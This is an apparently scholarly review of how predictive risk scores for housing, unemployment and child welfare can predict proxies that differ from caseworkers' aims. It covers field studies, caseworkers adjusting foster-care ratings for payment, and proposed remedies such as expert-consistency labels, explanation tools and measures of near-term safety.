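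### A housing score based on hospital and jail records

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied an unnamed US county that uses a predictive score to rank homeless people for housing. Enough units become vacant for fewer than half of the people who need one. The county used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that included questions about trading sex for money and running drugs. It worried that people would answer inaccurately and find the questions distressing, so it switched to a model that uses government records.

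A county worker checks that the applicant is eligible, runs the model and assigns the person to the waiting lists that match their score from 1 to 10. The model predicts whether each of three events will happen over the next 12 months if the person remains homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and at least one jail booking. Workers wanted the most vulnerable people to get housing first, and they doubted that these events identified those people.

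The researchers spoke to four county workers, five nonprofit staff and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They showed each person eight comic strips about how the tool was built, including one on the outcomes it predicts. Each strip had a blank panel where participants could suggest what the county should do, and the researchers then revealed what the county had done. Participants therefore discussed the tool's target directly, a topic the Allegheny interviews were not designed to cover.

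Several participants thought the target served the county more than the applicants. One formerly homeless person said it seemed to favor people who caused problems for others over people who were suffering themselves. A service provider thought the three events measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. The target captures some harm, since a psychiatric crisis is bad for the patient too, but someone can be beaten or exploited on the street without any of the three events occurring.

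Participants also described cases in which hospital records would misrepresent a person's health. Some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. A county worker gave the example of someone who went every week, then stopped after moving into a tent, though their health had probably worsened. A medical provider worried most about people who ate from garbage cans and slept beside busy roads to drown out the voices in their heads, yet never entered a psychiatric hospital. A model that learns from hospital use could give people like these lower scores as their situations get worse.

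Another provider argued that a young woman newly alone on the street was in far more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, but that she would score close to zero. The county partly addresses this by letting workers use a revised version of the questionnaire when an applicant has less than 90 days of records. That doesn't help a person whose records are long but uneventful.

Workers may also use the questionnaire when they think the score is wrong, and in rare cases they can request priority for someone. Workers said the county discouraged both. One worker had filed a request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. The questionnaire has a weakness too, since one participant said they had got in by being "a really good test taker".

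A few participants objected to ranking people for housing at all, so no change to the target would satisfy them. The study did not follow applicants afterwards, so it can't show how often people with low scores suffered serious harm. It does show that people with no AI training could identify specific problems with the target once somebody explained it to them.

### Job centers and the risk of long-term unemployment

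A Danish government agency uses a model that predicts whether a newly unemployed person is likely to stay out of work for a long time. This target seems to match caseworkers' formal task of helping people find jobs, except when a client is ill or has other problems to deal with first.

A 2020 study by Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt, summarized in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*, examined such tools. They challenged the assumption that an unemployed person's goal is always to get a job. For the most vulnerable clients, they suggested, it might be better to aim to clarify quickly how long their case will take. Job consultants worried about how the prediction would affect their judgment of these clients. Holten Møller pointed out that consultants can often tell for themselves who is likely to be unemployed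 for a long time. A forecast that confirms this does little to help them decide what to do next.

In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked caseworkers which decisions they did want help with. About 35 attended a workshop, but only nine or ten had worked in job centers. The participants discussed a fictional 40-year-old client with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on four decisions.

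| Decision about the client | AI may decide | AI may advise | AI should do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to switch to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

None of these decisions is about how long the client will be unemployed. The researchers chose the decisions, so the votes can't show that caseworkers preferred help with them to a forecast of unemployment. But the researchers observed that caseworkers struggled to understand the existing prediction and that its value was unclear to them and their clients.

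Some of the help caseworkers wanted was for persuading other people, more than for learning something new about the client. They thought advice from an AI system could help them persuade a manager to pay for a medical report, or convince a client that an internship had worked for people in a similar position.

The votes also made some decisions look simpler than they were. Many caseworkers at the workshop considered a request for medical records routine. In later interviews, caseworkers explained that a client might take the request as a sign of distrust, so they had to choose the right moment to ask.

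One interviewee described a client who had used cannabis for years. Under the rules, this did not excuse her from the requirements for people ready to work, such as applying for two jobs a week. The caseworker registered her as sick anyway so she could concentrate on starting treatment. If the decision kept her out of work for longer, it would count as a failure under the model's target, although it may have been the only realistic route to a job.

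*Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment* (Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, 2022), an audit carried out in dialogue with the agency, found that the Danish model did rely on clients' own knowledge, in the form of their estimates of how long they would take to find work. These estimates make the model better informed, but its forecast may partly repeat what the client has already said. The audit also found that the model used a person's "origin" and that its documentation did not fully match its code.

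Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared ways of selecting people for counseling in Flanders, Belgium. Counselors there also appeared to have valuable information that only they had. The employment service used the algorithm for only a small fraction of assignments.

Employment services also have to choose between helping the people at highest risk and helping those who would benefit most. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) analyzes a rule for Germany that prioritizes people with the highest predicted risk of being unemployed for at least 12 months. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) notes that services may instead target those who would benefit most from support. As at a hotline, these may not be the people at highest risk.

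### Foster care and ratings that workers adjust

After an investigation leads to a child's removal, caseworkers have to find a suitable foster home and keep the child from having to move again. Researchers have built few tools for this. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covered 50 publications, of which 28 dealt with predicting future maltreatment and only two with matching children to foster parents.

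*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a private nonprofit agency in Wisconsin that manages cases for the state. Saxena observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The state requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool, in which caseworkers rate a child on 104 items. They complete it within 30 days of the child's arrival or move to a new home, and then every six months.

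The designers of CANS intended it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs and plan care. The state now uses the ratings to recommend mental-health services, choose one of five levels of foster home and calculate the foster parents' payment, which rises with the child's recorded needs.

Unlike the AFST, CANS mainly measures a child's present needs, based on behavior over the past 30 days. Caseworkers care about those needs, but they also want the child to stay in a stable home, and the payment rule puts the two in conflict. If good foster parents take a child to therapy and the child's behavior improves, the next assessment lowers their pay. Caseworkers fear that the placement will then break down, so they overstate the child's needs on the assessment.

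One permanency consultant, whose job is to help children reach a lasting home, described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays. One foster parent then had to quit work to care for the child full-time. The staff knew this was coming, but CANS had no way to record it, so they edited the scores in advance.

Some adjustments were less clearly for the child's benefit. Some foster parents ran their homes like a business and expected the same payment for each new child. Caseworkers also changed scores when the recommended type of home was full, and then placed children in homes poorly equipped to care for them. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), an earlier paper from this fieldwork, 17 of the 20 interviewees called CANS the "rate-setting tool". One supervisor said the system exploited children for payment.

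New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a score without attracting attention. As a result, the records no longer reflected children's real needs, and some children went to services they did not need. In Allegheny, much of the disagreement with the score appears in the records as overrides, but workers at this agency hid their disagreement in the ratings, where a manager who counted overrides would miss it. A model trained on these records would learn from ratings that caseworkers had chosen to get a payment.

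The agency developed its own care-planning tool, Seven Essential Ingredients. Teams use it to discuss and score seven areas of a child's life, such as relationships and the capacity of caregivers. The agency's leaders refused to combine the scores into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate it. Most interviewees liked the tool, though many said it added to a heavy workload. The tool did not remove the conflict over CANS, which the state still required.

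A checklist for sex trafficking caused a different problem at the same agency. If a child over ten shows three "at-risk" signs or a single, more serious sign, caseworkers must refer the case to a specialist team. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees said the checklist drew their attention to signs they had not considered, but 15 said it missed important context. One supervisor's team was working with a foster child who had a history of sexual abuse and met several of the criteria, but the team saw no need for a referral. The researchers could not independently check whether the team was right. The specialists were also getting many calls that did not require their expertise.

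Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, used records from 277 families at a Midwestern agency to test whether standard risk assessments could predict if children would return to their parents. The best model based only on assessment scores was right 86.4 percent of the time, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. Its overall accuracy could be high because most children did return. The assessments cover parents' attitudes and how a family functions, while the outcome also depends on what a court decides. Only 145 families had the scores this model used, so the 16.7 percent may be based on very few cases.

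### What practitioners want from generative AI

Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, asked social-service practitioners in a Southeast Asian country what newer AI tools could do for them. The researchers held workshops with 27 practitioners in 2023 and built a prototype based on GPT-4. In 2024, another 24 practitioners tried the prototype with anonymized notes from their own cases.

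Practitioners most wanted help with paperwork, such as turning rough notes into reports in the formats that different organizations require. They also wanted help drawing together scattered information about a client and choosing what to do next. One worker with no formal training in cognitive behavioral therapy said the tool gave them an idea of where to start. Supervisors thought it could help them discuss cases with junior staff. Predicting a recorded event was not among the main requests, though the workshops began with an introduction to ChatGPT, which probably influenced what practitioners asked for.

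This kind of tool avoids some of the problems of a placement score. It can use details from the practitioner's own notes that no database field would hold, and its developers don't have to choose a single outcome or period. But someone who asks it for a "risk assessment" still has to specify which risk they mean and over what period. Zhang and Coston's experiment with hotline models suggests that AI systems can easily miss the intended target when nobody states it.

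Mistakes may also be harder to detect, because the county can check a placement forecast against what happened two years later, but there is no comparable test for a plausible summary of a family's problems. Participants worried that inexperienced workers would accept poor suggestions and lose the chance to develop their own judgment. They also worried about the privacy of clients' information.

### Which of the five differences recur

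The hotline evidence revealed five differences between a worker's aim and a model's target. Not all of them appear in the same form elsewhere.

| Difference | Housing score | Unemployment forecast | Foster-care ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Danger now or events over 12 months | Less clear, since both may concern the coming months | Reversed: workers look ahead, ratings look back 30 days |
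| Harm or proxy | Hospital and jail records stand in for vulnerability | Time out of work stands in for a client's needs | Visible behavior stands in for need |
| Agency's own action | Mostly other institutions' actions | Possible, but not measured | Payments influence the ratings |
| Information only the worker has | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What help can change | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the choice of services |

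In all three services, the tool relies on a proxy and workers have information that the tool lacks. This is because agencies build these tools from whatever they already record, while workers learn other things by talking to people.

Services differ most in how much the agency influences the outcome its model predicts. A child-protection agency helps to bring about the placement that its model predicts, but a housing office doesn't admit people to hospital or book them into jail. Other institutions can still distort the record of those outcomes. One formerly homeless man told Kuo and colleagues that he went to a hospital in severe pain but left after staff searched him for drugs three times. That could make him less likely to go back, and so less likely to be counted as at risk. The housing model does at least aim to predict what will happen if a person remains homeless, the kind of estimate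 Coston and colleagues wanted for hotlines.

A high score also doesn't show which kind of help would work. County workers said that some people who scored 10 were placed in housing programs with little support because those programs had vacancies, and some had traumatic experiences there. Another worker wanted a separate route for people who were fairly stable and needed only a little help. Moon and colleagues warn that in public services more widely, a "low risk" label can likewise exclude people who need only temporary assistance.

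These studies show that the problem extends beyond hotlines, but they don't show how common it is or how much harm it does. Most are small, and several come from the same research groups. The Danish evidence comes from one university, and the university that conducted the Allegheny interviews also led the housing study.

### Rationing help and imposing an investigation

Who is harmed by a wrong target depends on whether people want what the service offers. If a housing score puts the wrong person first, that person still gets a home, and the harm falls on someone further down the list. A placement score that sends an investigator to the wrong family harms that family. In both services, someone in serious danger may also be overlooked.

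Hotlines also ration, because they have a limited number of investigators, but they can choose to investigate fewer families. A housing office with too few homes has to turn people away whatever method it uses. If 100 people need housing and there are 40 homes, 60 will go without, and a better target can only change which 60. A hotline that doubts its score could investigate 30 families instead of 40 and spare the other ten. An imperfect proxy is therefore easier to defend when a service has to turn people away, provided that it works better than alternatives such as a questionnaire. The stakes can still be very high, since a person who doesn't get housing may die on the street.

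Missing records also have different effects in housing and child welfare. A homeless person who avoids hospitals may get a lower score and wait longer for housing. A parent who avoids public services may also get a lower score, which makes an unwanted investigation less likely but harms the child if the child is in danger.

The incentive to change a score also differs between services. Foster parents benefit when a caseworker exaggerates a child's needs, so errors tend to make those ratings too high. Parents facing an investigation would want a lower score. To catch both kinds of error, an agency would have to check for exaggerated needs in foster care and for problems that parents conceal during investigations.

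Job placement combines help with coercion. In Denmark, a caseworker can offer an internship as support, but can also cut the benefits of a client who doesn't meet the requirements. A client predicted to be unemployed long-term might therefore get more help, more obligations or both. The woman starting treatment for cannabis use could have lost income if she had been given an internship at the wrong time.

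## Consequences for deployment and proposed remedies

When a score predicts something other than what workers are trying to decide, the harm depends on how staff and managers use the score. Researchers have found four consequences through interviews, decision records and trials, and each needs a different remedy.

| Consequence | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Workers ignore the score | Change the target with workers' help, or use the score for another decision |
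| Workers follow it against their own judgment | Loosen default decisions and stop treating every override as an error |
| Workers misread it as a measure of present danger | Explain on the screen what it predicts |
| Managers grade workers on a goal they don't share | Measure near-term safety as well as later placement |

An agency can also do without a risk score, which avoids all four problems but gives up any benefit the score might bring. Few of these remedies have been tested on real decisions.

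### Learning from cases on which screeners agree

An agency that wants a better target than placement may find nothing suitable in its records. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, by Maria De-Arteaga and three colleagues, describes a way to build one from recorded outcomes and screeners' past decisions. Those decisions reflect concerns that the recorded outcomes miss, but some are mistakes, so the method uses a decision only when nearly all screeners would probably have made the same one.

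Suppose screeners almost always investigate when the parent of a newborn has a recent history of drug use, although most of these babies stay at home. A placement model treats a baby who stayed at home as an example of low risk, while the new method treats the same baby as high risk because screeners agreed on the need to investigate.

The method has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict from the records whether a screener investigated each past referral.
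2. Select the referrals for which this model is nearly certain, and correct, about the decision. In the hotline study, it had to give the screener's actual decision a probability of more than 95 percent.
3. Check that this certainty does not come from one or two screeners. Only one screener handled each referral, and the night shift may get different calls from the day shift. The researchers calculated how much each prediction would change if one screener's referrals counted slightly more in training. They kept a referral if no screener had more than a negligible influence. They also kept it if several screeners shared the influence and at least 80 percent of it favored the predicted decision.
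4. Give the referrals that pass these checks the screener's decision as their label, and give all others the recorded outcome.
5. Train the risk model to predict the combined label.

In symbols, with D for the decision, Y for placement within two years and A for the set of referrals that pass, the new label is

Yᴬ = D for referrals in A, and Y for all others

The new label is better than placement if, among the referrals in A, the screeners' decisions match the real risk to the child more often than placement does. Nobody can confirm this from the data, because the real risk isn't recorded. The method also fills some gaps in the outcome data. When screeners always close a certain kind of referral, there are no investigation results, so the model learns from the screeners' shared decision instead.

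The researchers tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had the AFST. They compared three models, one trained on placement, one on screeners' decisions and one on the combined label. For each model, they took the highest-scoring quarter of investigated referrals and counted how many had led to placement, to services or to a confirmed allegation. They had not trained any of the models on the last two outcomes.

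The model trained on decisions was much better than the placement model at finding families who received services or had a confirmed allegation, but much worse at predicting placement. The combined model did considerably better than the placement model on services and confirmed allegations, and about as well on placement. A simple regression performed similarly to a neural network, so a county could use the method without adopting a more complex model. The share of top-scoring referrals that involved a Black child was nearly the same with the placement model (48.8 percent) and the combined model (50.0 percent).

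These results suggest that screeners consistently noticed a kind of need that placement doesn't measure. They don't show that the combined model would make children safer. Investigators decide which allegations to confirm and which families to offer services, and they may share the screeners' assumptions. The researchers say their results are not a recommendation to deploy the method in child welfare.

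The main danger is that a model will learn an error that all the experts share. The researchers tested this with emergency-room data and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't. A model trained only on hospital admissions scored about 0.80. The combined model scored 0.86 when the experts judged most patients well and guessed about the rest, but 0.60 when every expert denied priority to every woman.

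A less uniform bias did not cause this damage. When the experts wrongly turned away 80 percent of the women who needed priority, the combined model still scored 0.81, because few of these decisions were predictable enough to enter the training labels. The method therefore filters out much ordinary bias but learns a bias that all the experts apply every time. At a hotline, this could be a rule of thumb that all new screeners learn, such as never sending anyone to visit a truant teenager.

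The researchers suggest comparing how often a model selects each group before and after changing the label. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where it worked. A large shift can warn of failure but doesn't prove it, because correcting a biased proxy would also change the gap.

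Another limitation, which matters especially for present safety, is that the method learns only from decisions a model can predict from the records. If a screener investigates because of how a caller describes a bruise, the model will rarely predict that decision with 95 percent certainty, so the referral keeps its placement label. The combined target can therefore capture what screeners agree on about family histories but little of what they learn from the call.

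### Choosing a target with practitioners

Agencies can also ask workers what a model should predict. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, a study of interface designs at the Allegheny hotline, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) recommend that developers choose prediction targets with workers. If managers want the target to change how workers decide, as Allegheny's managers did, the researchers think managers and workers should first work out what needs to improve.

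People choosing a target have to consider whether it is relevant to the agency's goal and whether a model can predict it. These criteria can conflict. Serious injury within a month is closer to a screener's concern than placement within two years, but it is so rare that a model may predict it poorly.

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested how software influences this choice. Their 48 participants were students in science and technical subjects who had learned some machine learning. They used a survey about the effects of COVID-19 on college students to define targets for two models, one to identify students whose mental health had suffered and the other to identify students whose academic performance had suffered. For each task, participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey items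 or join two with "or", which gave them 55 possible targets.

Whenever a participant tried a target, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of students meeting the target whom the model correctly identified. One version of the software made no recommendations, and the other three ranked the possible targets by relevance, by sensitivity or by both. Each participant used two of the four. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. Its judgments agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another.

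When the software showed no relevance scores, participants chose targets that were less relevant but easier to predict. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and move toward more predictable ones as they tried more options. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias", and displaying the relevance scores reduced it. Participants described their final choices as moderately relevant with every version of the software, so those who had moved toward less relevant targets probably didn't realize it.

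The students had lived through the situation they were modeling, but they had never run a service, and each task lasted at most 15 minutes. Experienced screeners might pay less attention to sensitivity. They might also reject the relevance scores, which compare wording and can't show whether placement is a good sign of harm. The experiment still suggests an easy precaution, which is to have practitioners rate the relevance of each possible target before they see how well a model predicts it.

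Workers also need some real power over the choice. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, most of them leaders, developers or analysts. Leaders and developers described trying to "convince" frontline workers that AI tools were valuable, and the reasons they gave for workers' doubts often differed from the workers' own. This evidence is thin because only four interviewees were frontline workers or their immediate leaders. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in Allegheny, where managers treated a disagreement about aims mainly as a lack of trust. A workshop on targets would probably repeat that mistake if its organizers had already settled on placement as the target.

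Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* that agencies should hear from the children and parents a model would affect. They suggest that community and advocacy groups could help families ask when an agency will use a score for or against a parent.

### Explaining the score

An agency that keeps the placement target can try to make the score easier to understand. In their interface study, Kawakami and colleagues discussed ten ideas, seven of them illustrated with sketches, with 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors. Not everyone had time to consider all ten.

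| Idea for the interface | Workers who expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove information and see the score change | 8 of 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

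Workers wanted to remove from the tool's inputs people who had no part in the child's life, such as dead relatives, and records that no longer described a parent. They suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change. Removing this information could correct some of the tool's mistakes about a family, but the adjusted score would still predict placement. Developers would also have to check that the score remained accurate after workers changed the inputs.

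The idea of showing similar cases drew the strongest objection. One supervisor said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." This objection applies to statistical prediction in general, so a better display would not resolve it.

The researchers asked five workers whether the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed, and all five said it did. One screener described the hotline's concern as "more safety than risk of removal." The researchers concluded that a better interface may bring only part of the possible benefit as long as this mismatch remains. They didn't build working versions of their ideas, so workers could rate only how useful they expected those ideas to be.

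In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a working explanation tool they built with screeners in Larimer County, Colorado. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the design of the county's risk model, was a co-author. Before designing the tool, the researchers watched three teams use the risk score on old referrals. One team said afterwards that it didn't know "enough of what the score means" to use it accurately.

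Sibyl's main screen lists the facts that raised or lowered a child's score, with a bar showing how much each contributed. For example, being an infant might raise the score, and having few past referrals might lower it. A method called SHAP calculates these contributions by dividing the difference between the child's prediction and the average prediction among the facts in the record.

Thirteen screeners tried Sibyl on real allegations with the names changed, paired with artificial family records. They found the list of contributions helpful in 91.8 percent of 73 case analyses. Another screen explained the target most directly, by showing what percentage of children with the same score had later entered care, but screeners found it helpful in only 20.5 percent of the analyses. Teams in Douglas County ignored percentages like the ones on that screen.

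Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether Sibyl led to better decisions. Screeners most often said they trusted a prediction because it matched their intuition, which doesn't show that they learned anything from the explanation. Some explanations were confusing. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's score and couldn't imagine how this protected the child.

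Explaining a score doesn't change what it predicts. A list of the factors behind a score can help a screener see why a child is likely to enter care, but not whether the child is safe tonight. Sibyl's wording may encourage screeners to confuse the two. Screeners already use the terms "risk" and "protective" factors for things that make abuse more or less likely. Sibyl adopted the terms because they were familiar, but it applies them to facts that raise or lower the predicted chance of placement.

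In their list of usability problems, the researchers recommend retraining the model on another target when the existing one isn't relevant to the decision. They ruled out this problem in Larimer because the developers had designed the model to provide relevant information. The researchers did not test that assumption with the screeners.

A sentence beside the number could address the misreading more directly. For a score of 20 in Larimer, it might read, "About 48 in 100 children with this score enter care within two years. The score does not measure danger today." Workers might skip the sentence, as they seem to skip the percentages, so an agency should test whether they remember it.

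### Using a long-run score for a long-run decision

A two-year forecast is more useful when the agency has time to act on it. Chor and colleagues recommend settling several things before building a model, including which decision it will inform, which children it will cover, what outcome it will predict and what staff can do in response. In their example, an agency wants to prevent foster placements from breaking down. Each month, a model ranks children in foster homes by their risk of having to move, and caseworkers use the ranking to decide who gets extra support first.

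A hotline could apply the same reasoning by keeping the score out of the decision to investigate. Screeners would base that decision on the allegation, the family's history and any danger to the child. Staff would then use the score to choose which families with closed referrals to offer voluntary help, such as parenting support. Larimer's teams can already offer services when they close a referral. If families could refuse without penalty, a mistaken high score would lead to an unnecessary offer instead of an unwanted investigation.

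Chor and colleagues describe their framework but don't test this arrangement. The closest evidence is the Northampton County trial, but it can't show whether voluntary help alone would work, because its families were already under investigation and the score increased placements as well as services.

The agency would probably need a new model, because version 2 of the AFST was trained on investigated children and this program would serve families whom nobody had investigated. The agency would also have to choose between the families at highest risk and those most likely to benefit. For a program with 100 places, Chor and colleagues suggest judging a model by the share of the 100 highest-scoring children who go on to have the predicted outcome. In an invented example, one list might contain 40 children who would otherwise enter care, and the program helps four of them stay home. Another list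 might contain only 20 such children, but the program helps eight of them stay home. The first list would score twice as high on this measure but prevent half as many placements.

Parents may not feel free to refuse an offer from an agency that can seek to remove their children. The agency could promise not to investigate parents for refusing, and keep refusals out of the data that later scores use. A county that removes the score from screening could also lose the kind of benefit that Larimer's hospital results suggest.

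### Measuring near-term safety

An agency that only counts overrides can't tell mistaken overrides from sound ones. To learn more, it would have to record why staff departed from the score and what happened to the child soon afterwards.

A short list of override reasons would be easier to analyze than free text. Staff could choose among outdated or wrong records, information from the caller, no present danger, help already in place, and little chance that a visit would achieve anything. If "no present danger" were the most common reason, teaching staff how the model works would probably not reduce overrides much. Analysts should also review decisions that agreed with the score, because override figures don't include cases where screeners followed the score against their own judgment.

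One supervisor in the interface study suggested judging decisions only by placements and re-referrals within 90 days, because later events may have nothing to do with the original call, as when a single mother dies and her child enters care. This would shorten the follow-up period but keep the same proxies. Counting a later placement as proof of a good decision seemed wrong to one screener, because staff screen a family in partly to get help that prevents a placement. The screener wanted evaluations to recognize good results too, such as a child receiving services.

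A county could measure near-term safety more directly by counting injuries and emergency visits in the 30 days after a call and reporting them alongside the two-year results. Grimon and Mills left this period out of their main analysis because an investigation can prompt a visit to a doctor. A county could reduce this problem by counting injuries separately from checkups and comparing closed referrals mainly with other closed referrals.

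One year of data would still include too few injury visits to show reliably whether the closed referrals were unusually dangerous. Suppose supervisors close 300 high-scoring referrals a year, and an injury visit normally follows 1 percent of them within a month. The county would expect three visits. Even if the closed referrals were no more dangerous than usual, chance would produce six or more visits in about one year out of 12. The county would have to combine several years of data, and could also ask experienced reviewers to judge a sample of files without seeing the scores.

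Workers may fear any new measurement. Two of the staff in the interface study worried that managers would use feedback on past decisions against them, even though the researchers had asked workers to imagine that nobody else would see it. Keeping this feedback out of individual performance reviews would make honest reporting more likely. Agencies also face pressure from the courts. Some interviewees in Kawakami and colleagues' study of agency decision-makers worried that lawyers could use a tool's output as evidence for or against the agency. Managers with that worry have a reason to discourage staff from closing high-scoring referrals, even if official policy leaves the choice to workers.

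### Doing without a risk score

Predicting a target closer to harm does not guarantee that a tool will be useful. Illinois's child-welfare department hired an outside firm to identify investigated children at risk of serious injury or death within two years. According to Chor and colleagues, the model classified too many children as high risk and missed some who later suffered severe harm, and the department stopped using it.

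Chor and colleagues recommend comparing a new model with a simple alternative, such as ranking children by one or two facts in their records. If the model is only slightly better, the agency may prefer a rule that workers and parents can understand. It could also decide that neither is good enough.

Deciding whether to use a tool is easier before the agency has committed to it. In Kawakami and colleagues' study of agencies, some staff doubted that AI tools were valid or useful and said that colleagues sometimes ignored their doubts. Others said that contracts with private companies had left them unable to examine ethical problems properly. An agency could require access to test results in the contract and give someone outside the project the power to stop it.

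Software can also help screeners without predicting anything about a family. It could collect a household's records, put them in date order and point out gaps. One screener in the interface study described a child with serious behavioral-health problems who had been treated in another county. The tool had no record of the treatment and gave a low score, but staff screened the referral in. An alert that records might be missing would help in such a case, whether the screener was concerned with this week or the next two years.

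A search tool for laws and policies could help in counties like those in Colorado, where staff have to decide whether an allegation meets a legal definition. It could find the relevant passage, and the worker would then apply it. Developers of these tools don't need a target variable, but they still decide which results appear first, and a long list of old referrals might sway a screener as much as a high score. A missing record or an outdated policy could also lead to a bad decision.

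If the score helped in Larimer mainly by drawing attention to a family's history, a summary of records might provide much of the same benefit. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning referrals to teams that see a risk score, a summary without a score, or neither.

### Questions to answer before deployment

An agency considering a score should be able to answer these questions before workers use it on real families:

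- What can workers do when they see a high score? In Larimer, many high-scoring families already had an open case.
- Does the law allow a forecast to influence this decision? Colorado's rules tie an investigation to the new allegation, however long the family's history.
- What would workers still need to know if the model predicted its target perfectly? For a placement score, that includes whether the child is in danger now.
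- Who chose the target, and did they judge its relevance before seeing how well a model could predict it? Guo and colleagues found that people drifted toward predictable targets when the software did not show relevance.
- How well does the model identify harm that it was not trained to predict, and does it beat a simple rule? In the expert-consistency study, the placement model missed many families who needed services.
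- When will workers see the score, and will it set a default? Douglas teams, who saw it late and had no default, mostly explained away surprising scores, while some Allegheny staff followed scores against their own judgment.
- Can workers explain what the score predicts when someone tests them? Allegheny's screeners reported in a survey that they understood the score, but later interviews found confusion about how to use it.
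- How will the agency tell a justified override from a mistake? A placement a year later doesn't show that a child was in danger on the day of the call.
- What result would make the agency withdraw the score, and who has the authority to do it? Illinois dropped its model only after it had produced misleading warnings about children.
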